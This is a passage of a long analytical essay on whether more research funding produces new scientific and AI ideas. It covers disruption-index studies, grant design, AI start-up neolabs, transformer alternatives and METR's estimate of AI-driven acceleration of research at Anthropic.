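A score of 1 means that nobody cites the new paper's references any more, and −1 means that everybody cites them together with the new paper.

Suppose five later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and three cite only its references. The score is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. Now suppose the new paper had also cited one famous older paper. Two of the five cite that paper too, so they now count as citing both, and ten other papers cite the famous paper but not the new one. The score drops to (3 − 4)/20, or −0.05, though the new paper's idea is the same. If a database were missing the reference list, only the seven papers that cite the new one would count, and the score would be 1, the maximum. Much of the dispute about the index concerns the effects of long or missing reference lists.

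### Small teams and large teams

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans computed the disruption index for about 42 million papers, as well as patents and software projects. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2019. As teams grew from one person to fifty, the disruption of their papers fell by 70%. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most-cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. Single authors also drew on older and less popular work.

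People who like unusual problems may prefer to work alone. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes, and controlled for the subject. About two-thirds of the difference between small and large teams remained. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between scientists, but a scientist may still choose a small team for one kind of problem and a large team for another. Computer science was one of the few exceptions to the pattern. The data covered journals, whereas computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, so the study is weak evidence about AI.

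Funding small teams may not be enough to produce new directions. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from large government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may write what they expect reviewers to like, or that a funded plan may keep a team from changing its research direction.

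Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, think small teams score higher because of how the disruption index works. Larger teams cite more references, which lowers their scores. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those in single-author papers, the advantage of small teams reversed. They also proposed a new measure, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. By this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

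Huang and Xie tested both measures on lists of papers that experts had recognized as breakthroughs. The original index ranks a Nobel-winning paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 55% for computer-science papers that won Test of Time awards and 26% for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. The new measure scores at least 94% on every list.

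But famous papers have an advantage in this test. Suppose a new paper cites an older one that has 5,000 citations, and 30% of the papers that cite the new paper also cite the older one. If the new paper has 10,000 citations, its score against the older paper is (7,000 − 3,000)/12,000, or 0.33. If it has ten citations, the score is (7 − 3)/5,007, or almost zero. Prizewinning papers tend to have many citations, so they would score well even if they had replaced nothing.

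Lin, Yang and Wu objected that the new measure also depends on the length of the reference list, but in the opposite direction. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026), which describes this exchange, tested several such indices against two standards and found none that met both, so for now a funder has no good reason to prefer teams of three to teams of eight.

### Whether science has become less disruptive

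In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that disruption had fallen in almost every field. They used about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents, and counted citations for five years after publication. In the physical sciences the average disruption score fell from 0.36 to about zero. Research spending grew enormously over the same period, so the result seemed to support the view that money mostly pays for more work on existing ideas.

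Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a fault in plotting software had left almost a million papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 out of the published histograms, though the averages still included them. In a similar database, 97% of the papers with perfect scores had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these and found that 93 did have references. As entries with missing references became rarer over the years, the average score fell. Excluding the perfect scores almost eliminated the decline for papers and made it much smaller for patents.

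Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the entries they could check in their critics' database were not research. These included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. The database behind the 2023 study contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst's team looked up, and recorded the references correctly for 45 of those. Park and colleagues then applied their critics' own statistical model, which separately adjusts for papers without references. Disruption still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, roughly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

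*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption" (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026).

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A fall of 0.082 is too large to dismiss, but it is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences. The comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for other changes in how scientists cite. Still, bad records probably explain a good part of the famous curve, though some decline remains after accounting for them.

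*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the paper, and many of the studies use the same index and overlapping data, so they are far from 105 independent confirmations. A few studies don't use citations. One of these analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

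Among 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020, the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly half to under a fifth, but the number of highly disruptive papers per year hardly changed. Taken at face value, this means that half a century of growth in research added almost nothing but refinements of existing work. But longer reference lists lower disruption scores, so the number of truly new papers could have risen undetected.

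### What the index misses

A fundamental advance can build on earlier papers without making them obsolete. In 1995 Wolfgang Ketterle's group made a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted seventy years earlier. Ketterle shared a Nobel Prize for this, but Wu, Wang and Evans use the group's paper as an example of work that develops existing ideas, because later authors almost always cite it together with its predecessors.

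The transformer paper would score low because its references include widely used techniques, such as residual connections, that many researchers cite for reasons unrelated to transformers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60,000 later papers cite only the transformer paper, 40,000 also cite one of its references, and 300,000 cite only the references. The score would be 0.05, close to that of a forgotten paper, even though the transformer displaced the LSTM.

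Slow recognition causes further errors. A five-year count would have missed Linnainmaa's long-overlooked thesis on backpropagation. Researchers also stop citing an idea's source once the idea becomes standard textbook material. The index may still be useful for comparing millions of papers, but a funder can't use it to judge whether a field has produced the one idea it needed.

### Why large fields keep citing the same papers

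Adding researchers might make it harder for a new idea to get attention. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects for "Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" (2021) and found that citations become more concentrated as a field grows. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year.

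Chu and Evans think that readers who can't keep up fall back on well-known papers, and that authors then have to present new work as a variation on those papers. When too many papers arrive at once, none gets enough attention to spread. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, a personal essay by an immunologist with more than fifty years in the field, describes much the same experience.

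Chu and Evans followed each field over time rather than comparing different fields, such as mathematics and medicine. But they could not randomly assign which fields grew. If a field has found the right framework, it may attract more people, and its researchers may keep citing the same papers for good reason, as biologists still rely on the structure of DNA.

In genetics, *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* reports that many highly promising human genes get little attention, even though researchers could study them with existing technology. Likely reasons include existing knowledge about other genes, the availability of laboratory materials, grants, and the career prospects of young scientists. A larger budget would not remove most of these obstacles.

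### Crowding in machine learning

As AI research has grown, its topics have become more concentrated. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks the topics of papers at five leading AI venues from 2017 to 2025. At one devoted to language, the number of papers on large language models rose from almost nothing before 2022 to about 445 in 2025. Even as the venue expanded, the number of papers on older topics, such as finding names in a text or correcting grammar, did not grow.

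*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the terms that papers use. Physics and mathematics papers were about as varied after 2022 as before, but computer-science papers became more alike. The paper attributes this change to researchers converging on deep learning and generative AI, rather than to their using the same chatbots to choose or describe their topics.

Counting research topics can't show that researchers are neglecting a better idea. One general method can replace many specialized ones, as when a single language model translates, finds names and corrects grammar. The label "large language model" can also cover both a radically new architecture and a small variation on an old one. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that the dominance of one architecture narrows the search and may leave the field stuck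 with a merely adequate design. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much this has slowed progress.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* also lists several studies of AI, with mixed results. One found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, when deep learning was replacing older methods. Another found that AI patents had become less disruptive over two decades. A third, by Jurowetzki and colleagues, followed 143,000 AI researchers from 2000 to 2021 and found that those who moved from universities to companies later published work that was less cited, less novel and less disruptive. High salaries may therefore draw people away from exploratory research. But companies keep some of their best work secret, which would make their researchers look less original than they are.

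### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Established researchers can keep a field from changing direction even if they do nothing to keep others out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. It defined each subfield by the content of its papers rather than by who cited whom. It compared these subfields with about 31,000 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive, matched on traits such as age and citations to a key paper.

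After a scientist died, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Non-collaborators wrote 38% more papers that eventually ranked among the most-cited 1% in medicine and biology, but no more of the least-cited ones. Most of the additional authors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central problems but drew on different literature, and often did not cite the dead scientist.

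Deaths are useful here because scientists don't usually die in response to the state of their field. Publication in the two groups of subfields had followed the same course before the deaths. The main results also held for sudden deaths, so they can't be explained by dying scientists arranging their succession. The study is weaker on why outsiders had stayed away. Only three of the 452 scientists who died had recently sat on the government panels that review grants, and only three had recently edited journals, so few could have blocked rivals directly. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous person. In line with this, newcomers entered more readily when the scientist had been more eminent and when the remaining researchers were less closely connected.

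The newcomers' work did not score especially high on the disruption index. They may have changed the direction of their fields through many modest steps, or the index may again have failed to capture something.

The total number of government grants behind papers in these subfields rose by about 5%, which is within the margin of error, but the number behind non-collaborators' work rose by about 12%. Research can therefore take new directions without much additional funding if different people get to do it.

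### Grants that allow failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised Capecchi to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all the money into it anyway. Four years later it was working, and the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won a Nobel Prize in 2007.

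*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; final version 2011) tells this story to introduce a study of whether funders could make such gambles less dangerous. An ordinary NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, chose people instead of projects. It typically supported them for five years, usually renewed the support at least once, and let them change direction at will. Those it dropped still got two years of funding while they looked for other money. The first review was lenient, in that only about 15% of the scientists lost their support and how much they had published made little difference. At the second review, 28% lost it, and their results did affect the decision.

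The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists who already look exceptional, so a simple comparison with other scientists could mistake the effect of their talent for the effect of its grants. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and depended mostly on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the Hughes group, left out people with no good match, and compared how each scientist's output changed over time. This removes the effect of any fixed difference in ability, but the judges may still have recognized people who were about to try something bold.

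On these estimates, the Hughes programme raised the number of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. The scientists also wrote 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work, which is hard to explain if the institute had only selected people who would have succeeded anyway. After the appointment, they changed topics more than the prizewinners did, and the terms describing their papers were newer. The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, and the Hughes group pulled ahead only after four or five, so an evaluation at the end of an ordinary three-year grant would have found no benefit.

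Hughes investigators also had more money than scientists with NIH grants, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues cite separate research in which additional NIH funding had little effect on citations. This suggests that money alone did not produce the result, but that research covered a much broader group of scientists. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that the programme would work as well at a larger scale, because it accepts only exceptionally promising people.

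### Spending more or spending differently

The Hughes result is the best evidence here that money can buy new directions. The institute paid for freedom and time, and its researchers produced more new topics, more failures and more highly cited work. The deaths of leading scientists show that a field's direction can depend heavily on who feels free to enter it. Both findings favour changing how funders spend over simply spending more. The evidence that ordinary funding only adds to established work is weaker, because it relies on a doubtful index or on counts of topics.

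Neither study measured anything as rare as the transformer. Papers in the top 1% are far more common, and a programme that doubles their number might have a much larger or smaller effect on new architectures. Because tests in AI are quick, AI researchers may also need less patience from funders than geneticists do, except when an idea takes years to work out before it can be tested.

A funder could use a lottery to test how grant terms affect new directions. From 200 qualified applicants, it could draw 100 at random for seven years of support with no fixed project, and give the other 100 the same amount per year for specific projects, with a review every two years. Neither talent nor money could then explain a difference between the groups. The funder would also need a better measure of success than citations, such as how many of the resulting methods other developers had adopted ten years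 later.

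## What AI companies and start-ups are buying now

Investors are already running a rough version of this experiment. Since 2024 they have given billions of dollars to small groups of researchers who think AI needs something beyond today's language models, mostly without asking for a product soon. They did not choose the groups by lottery, so the results will be harder to interpret, but the sums are far larger than any ordinary research grant.

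*A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) reports two counts of these research-first companies, which investors call neolabs. One included more than 40 companies that had raised over $40 billion since 2024, and the other included 29, founded since June 2024, that had raised $23 billion. Even the larger total, raised over more than two years, is only about 4% of the AI industry's capital expenditure for 2026. Some of the neolabs' money also pays for fairly conventional work. Thinking Machines Lab, a neolab, already has products and was earning money at a rate of more than $100 million a year by September.

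### Exploratory work at the large laboratories

The large laboratories don't publish how much they spend on exploratory research. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The rest could include a lot of exploratory research, but it also covered synthetic data and unreleased models. Even a tiny share of a laboratory's spending could be a large amount. At Anthropic's recent rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter for compute and infrastructure, 1% would come to about $1 billion in two and a half years, and few of the start-ups have raised more than that.

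The complaint that laboratories put products first comes mostly from well-known researchers. Andrej Karpathy had more freedom in his first years at OpenAI than when he rejoined in 2023, when he reportedly found little room for fundamental research, and he left again after about a year. Richard Sutton has said that basic research is hard to fund, but he is famous enough to raise money for his own work, so this presumably applies more to lesser-known researchers. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, has said that language models "sucked the oxygen out of the room." He thought AI had advanced faster around 2015, with perhaps a thousandth as many people, because they explored more directions. His claim about speed is hard to reconcile with what language models have achieved since, though he may be right that people explored more directions then. He also has an interest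 in the answer, because he has founded a company to pursue a different approach.

Meta offered some researchers record pay in 2025, but that October it also cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, some of them at FAIR, the basic-research laboratory that Yann LeCun had founded. LeCun left the next month. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, left in January 2026, writing that he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. The big companies still do some exploratory research. In November 2025, for example, Google researchers published Hope, an experimental model design that keeps modifying its own memory as it reads.

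The departures suggest that commercial pressure pushes some exploratory research out of the large companies without ending it. The boom that made these companies focus on products also let some people who disagreed raise very large sums elsewhere.

### Record pay for people already in the field

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that such offers went to only a few senior people. In August The New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme.

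These offers mainly moved people between employers. When Mark Zuckerberg introduced Meta's new laboratory in a memo that June, he named 11 recruits, seven from OpenAI and the rest from other AI companies. The start-ups have drawn on the same pool. All four founders of Discovery Loop, a company that wants to automate research, came from Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). High pay may also be attracting students to the field, but those who started a doctorate in 2025 will probably finish around 2030.

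Hiring researchers from elsewhere can still change what they work on. If a start-up hires 50 researchers who spent a tenth of their time on exploratory work at a large laboratory, and has them do only that, the field gains the equivalent of 45 full-time exploratory researchers without training anyone. The Hughes programme worked similarly, by giving established scientists more freedom.

The start-ups could also hire many more people than they do. Jeff Dean, Discovery Loop's chief executive and formerly Google's chief scientist, writes that thousands applied within 24 hours of its launch. The team has 43 people (Dean 2026, *Our Seed Round*). The company has raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million per person, far more than it could sensibly spend on salaries in its first few years. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised about five times as much per employee. Sums this large make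 sense mainly as budgets for compute.

High pay doesn't always attract recruits, either. In late 2024 Vik Bajaj, who later co-founded Project Prometheus with Jeff Bezos, tried to recruit Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech, and her husband, the engineer Benedikt Jenik. AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026) describes an offer letter that Reuters saw. It would have given the couple 35% of the company and a joint salary of $1 million a year, rising to $2 million after three months. Anandkumar would have been in charge of the company's scientific vision. The couple had already started their own company, Accelerated Understanding, and carried on with that instead.

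### Seven companies looking for something different

| Company | Money raised | Staff | Stated idea | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $7–8 billion, latest deal July 2026 | Over 50 | Secret | None |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | Not known | Learning from video and physical interaction | Theory papers |
| Core Automation (Tworek) | Not known | Not known | Learning that continues after release | None known |
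| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion, latest round October 2026 | About two dozen | Training with less data | None known |
| Discovery Loop (Dean) | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | 43 | Automated research | None |
| Accelerated Understanding | Undisclosed | Not known | Neural operators for physics | Founders' earlier research |
| Pathway | $10 million in 2024, later rounds not known | Not known | Reasoning without words | Paper on a small model, August 2026 |

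Several of these companies want models to learn from their work the way a new employee does. Models normally don't, because developers fix their parameters before releasing them. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Core Automation's founders, Tworek once expected large-scale reinforcement learning to lead to AGI, perhaps in 2025. Then he saw test scores rise while the models still struggled with real users' vague and changing tasks. Each time a model failed at something new, people had to collect examples and retrain it.

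Tworek is not satisfied with either of the two existing remedies. A user can put new information into the text the model reads, but the model loses it when the conversation ends or the text gets too long. Developers can keep adjusting the parameters, but this takes a lot of data and can destroy older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Core Automation wants an architecture that contains its own rules for learning from experience. This goal clearly identifies what is missing, but like an order for "better generalization", it doesn't specify what the rules would be. Tworek's co-founder Rohan Anil, who helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini models, adds that an architecture is worthless if it can't run efficiently on real hardware. That makes commercial sense, but it also means that Hooker's hardware lottery will limit what the company looks for.

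LeCun also wants AI to have persistent memory, understand the physical world, and be able to reason and plan, according to the announcement that Fortune (2025) quotes. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion when it was less than three months old. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Bezos's investment office among its backers. LeCun prefers a method called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes computation on details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead predicts a condensed description of what comes next, which can omit such details. This changes what a network learns to predict, but the network can still be a transformer.

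SSI has said the least about its work. In July, NVIDIA described that work only as a new research direction. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated rumours in August that SSI had a model whose parameters change as it reads, and the investor Gavin Baker said a launch was near, but it had not happened by late November. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) found that SSI had released no model, paper or demonstration in the 29 months since it began. NVIDIA's praise for SSI's research is weak evidence because, as FutureSearch points out, NVIDIA is a partner and investor. NVIDIA invested about $5 billion, according to Reuters and Bloomberg reports cited in it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*, and will probably get much of it back when SSI buys its chips.

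Several well-funded teams are now working separately on continual learning, which may be what current AI lacks. If it isn't, they may all be overlooking the same thing, as the large laboratories may be. Two other companies are taking different approaches. Flapping Airplanes wants models to learn from less data, and Discovery Loop is pursuing a better way of searching rather than a particular idea. Dean claims at least ten times the productivity per person that his team has seen elsewhere, but hasn't published the measurements.

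Researchers who leave a large company soon face commercial pressure again. Globes reports that some of SSI's investors are thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. Asher Spector, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, told Bloomberg that getting 10% more out of every chip would be worth a great deal. That is true, but large laboratories already pay for this kind of refinement. AMI's chief executive now says its models will complement language models, whereas LeCun has long argued that language models can't lead to human-level AI. Accelerated Understanding will sell to businesses first. These companies can still do exploratory research, but each has an easier goal to fall back on.

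### What the alternatives to the transformer can do

State-space models, such as Gu and Dao's Mamba, have the longest record. They carry a fixed-size state through the text, as an LSTM does, but train in parallel. A transformer keeps keys and values for every earlier word, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A state-space model's memory use doesn't grow, but its state can't hold every detail, so after reading a phone book it may not be able to reproduce a particular number.

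In 2024 researchers led by NVIDIA compared a transformer, a pure state-space model and a hybrid of the two at a useful size, with eight billion parameters and the same 3.5 trillion units of training text. The pure state-space model matched the transformer on many tests but did worse when it had to copy from the text or learn from examples in it. The hybrid, which used attention in only four of its 56 layers, beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 percentage points on 12 standard tests. The researchers predicted that it could also generate text up to eight times as fast. Other developers have since released hybrids, including Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Next of September 2025 replaces three out of four attention layers with a recurrent method.

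MiniMax used a form of attention that needs less compute in most layers of a model it released in June 2025, then returned to full attention for the next one that October. Its developers said the first method had looked as good in small tests, but larger models using it were worse at multi-step reasoning. The leading American companies keep their architectures secret, so outsiders can't tell how far they have moved towards hybrids.

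Hybrids mainly reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts, and nobody has shown a gain that grows with compute the way the transformer's did. The state-space approach to language behind them grew out of university research, and Gu and Dao developed Mamba at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton. Rich companies then tested the approach at sizes that few universities could afford. In this case, money much more clearly sped up proving the approach than inventing it.

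Latent-reasoning models can reason without putting each step into words. Anil says the problem they address is a lack of depth. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and about a hundred, and then has to produce a word. A model that reasons step by step can do more computation by writing intermediate words, because each one gives it another pass through the layers. But each step reduces thousands of internal numbers to the choice of one word. A latent-reasoning model feeds those numbers back into itself directly. When Meta researchers tried this on a small model in 2024, it solved 97% of a set of logic puzzles that required planning, compared with about 78% for written reasoning. It did worse on school mathematics, solving 34% of problems compared with 43%.

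Pathway's model, BDH-CQ, is the newest of this kind. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that the transformer is badly suited to learning over time and that written reasoning is merely glued on top of it. Pathway tested BDH-CQ, which has only 150 million parameters, on the ARC-AGI puzzles of 2019, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. The company claims that running the model can cost as little as an eleventh of what one of OpenAI's leading models costs (Live Science, *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*). A small model built for one kind of puzzle should be cheaper than a general one that can also write software, so this comparison is weak evidence about the architecture.

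In 2025 a Singapore company, Sapient, announced a brain-inspired model with 27 million parameters that did surprisingly well on the same puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, confirmed a score of 32%. It then replaced the new architecture with an ordinary transformer of the same size and got nearly the same result. Most of the improvement came from letting the model revise its answer repeatedly. Pathway's claim needs the same check, using a transformer given the same training data, compute and number of attempts.

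Neural operators have the best results outside language. An ordinary network turns one list of numbers into another, so a change in the resolution of the data can require a new network. A neural operator learns to turn one continuous pattern into another, such as today's temperatures across the Atlantic into tomorrow's, and can use coarse or fine measurements. FourCastNet, a weather model that Anandkumar helped to build at NVIDIA, used a neural operator in place of attention. In 2022 its developers reported that it produced a week's forecast in under two seconds and matched the leading conventional system's short-range forecasts of large-scale conditions. A year later Huawei researchers published Pangu-Weather, which used a transformer and beat the conventional system, so the neural operator was not essential to the advance.

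Accelerated Understanding says its new model took in five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about five million times as much as the flagship models of Anthropic and Google. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a cube of air with 17,000 measuring points along each edge already contains about five trillion values, and neighbouring values are usually almost the same, unlike neighbouring words. The claim is about how much data the model can process, and the company has yet to show how accurately it predicts what happens next.

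### What would count as evidence, and by when

The start-ups' lack of results so far is weak evidence against them. Suppose that, without them, a big idea would arrive once every ten years on average, and that each of 30 start-ups adds the 2% chance per year from the earlier example. The expected number of big ideas then rises from 0.1 to 0.7 a year. After one year without a big idea, someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the start-ups add this much or nothing should be 65% sure that they add nothing. After five such years, that figure should be 95%. At least one big idea within five years would make the same person only 71% sure that the start-ups help, because there was a 39% chance of one without them.

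The start-ups' own plans also point to a wait of several years. LeCun has indicated that AMI may not have a product for about five years. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives a median date of March 2028 for AMI's first public release, and a 21% chance that AMI's models beat the best language models on a recognized test by the end of 2027. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, which may have lowered the estimate. FutureSearch also thinks the neolabs are unlikely to catch up with the large laboratories, but a start-up that doesn't catch up could still supply the idea that the most successful laboratory uses.

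If, by the end of 2028, one of these companies published a method that clearly beat well-tuned transformers at several model sizes, and rival developers adopted it, that would be good evidence that money brings ideas sooner. The evidence would be weaker if the founders had the idea before they raised the money, because the money would then have paid only for showing that it worked.

If nothing of the kind has appeared by the end of 2030, after tens of billions of dollars and LeCun's five years, the view that big ideas can't be hurried will look much stronger. It would also look stronger if the next big idea came from a university group with a small budget. One such case would be weak evidence, though, because far more people work in universities than in neolabs.

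The compute view would be more plausible if the successful method showed little advantage in small models and several groups found it within months of each other, soon after they could run large enough experiments. SSI expects to have ten times its current compute by about mid-2027, so it could provide an early example. A small model like Pathway's would be evidence against this view if its advantage held across many kinds of task and its developers could have trained it on 2017 computers.

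All these tests depend on companies publishing what they find. The large laboratories could adopt a new architecture without telling anyone. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI, the best-funded company in the table, will still have released nothing by the end of 2028. Failures are even easier to miss, because start-ups that run out of ideas usually change their plans or sell themselves to a larger company. A fair count would require listing the companies and their stated aims now.

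## Whether AI systems can supply the missing researchers

Discovery Loop is betting that AI systems can do much of the research that companies once had to hire people to do. The large laboratories already pay for AI research labour. According to Patel, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who rely on agents most each used about $1,000 worth a day early in the summer of 2026 and more than $7,000 worth a day by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, that would come to $1.75 million per person over 250 working days. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI. Patel cites Anthropic's own count, which found that Claude led more than 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February.

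Hiring lets more people work at once, but each of them still reads, thinks and writes code at the usual human speed. AI can also make each step faster. In the earlier waiting-time example, ten teams needed nine years on average, five for the search and four for a fixed delay, and ten times as many teams needed 4.5. Suppose instead that the ten teams work ten times as fast, and that three of the four fixed years are spent absorbing earlier results and building on them. The search then takes six months, those three years shrink to about four months, and the remaining year is unchanged, so the average wait falls to 1.8 years. But if all four years are a wait for cheaper chips, the average is 4.5 years, the same as with ten times as many teams.

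### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI systems. Anthropic invited METR's staff to examine internal data while the company was preparing to go public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

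In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed some fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

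The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before recent models used only inside Anthropic raised it to 1.9.

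When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming less useful for measuring progress, because the best models now get nearly everything right on them.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would have raised the pace to about 1.7 by itself. Using the figure for all developers, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025.

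Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it might still disagree with the conclusion. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

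Anthropic's statements were more cautious in public than in private. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The result also surprised people who follow the question closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year.

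### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the hidden evidence. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling the researchers' speed. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all of the acceleration. If compute and methods each used to contribute half of the progress, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

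Researchers also need experiments to improve methods. Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, so research effort is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the effort takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

The necessary speed-up then grows, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this. Anthropic's staff still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to contribute more each month to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that the speed-up needed today is perhaps tenfold, with a wide margin either way. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

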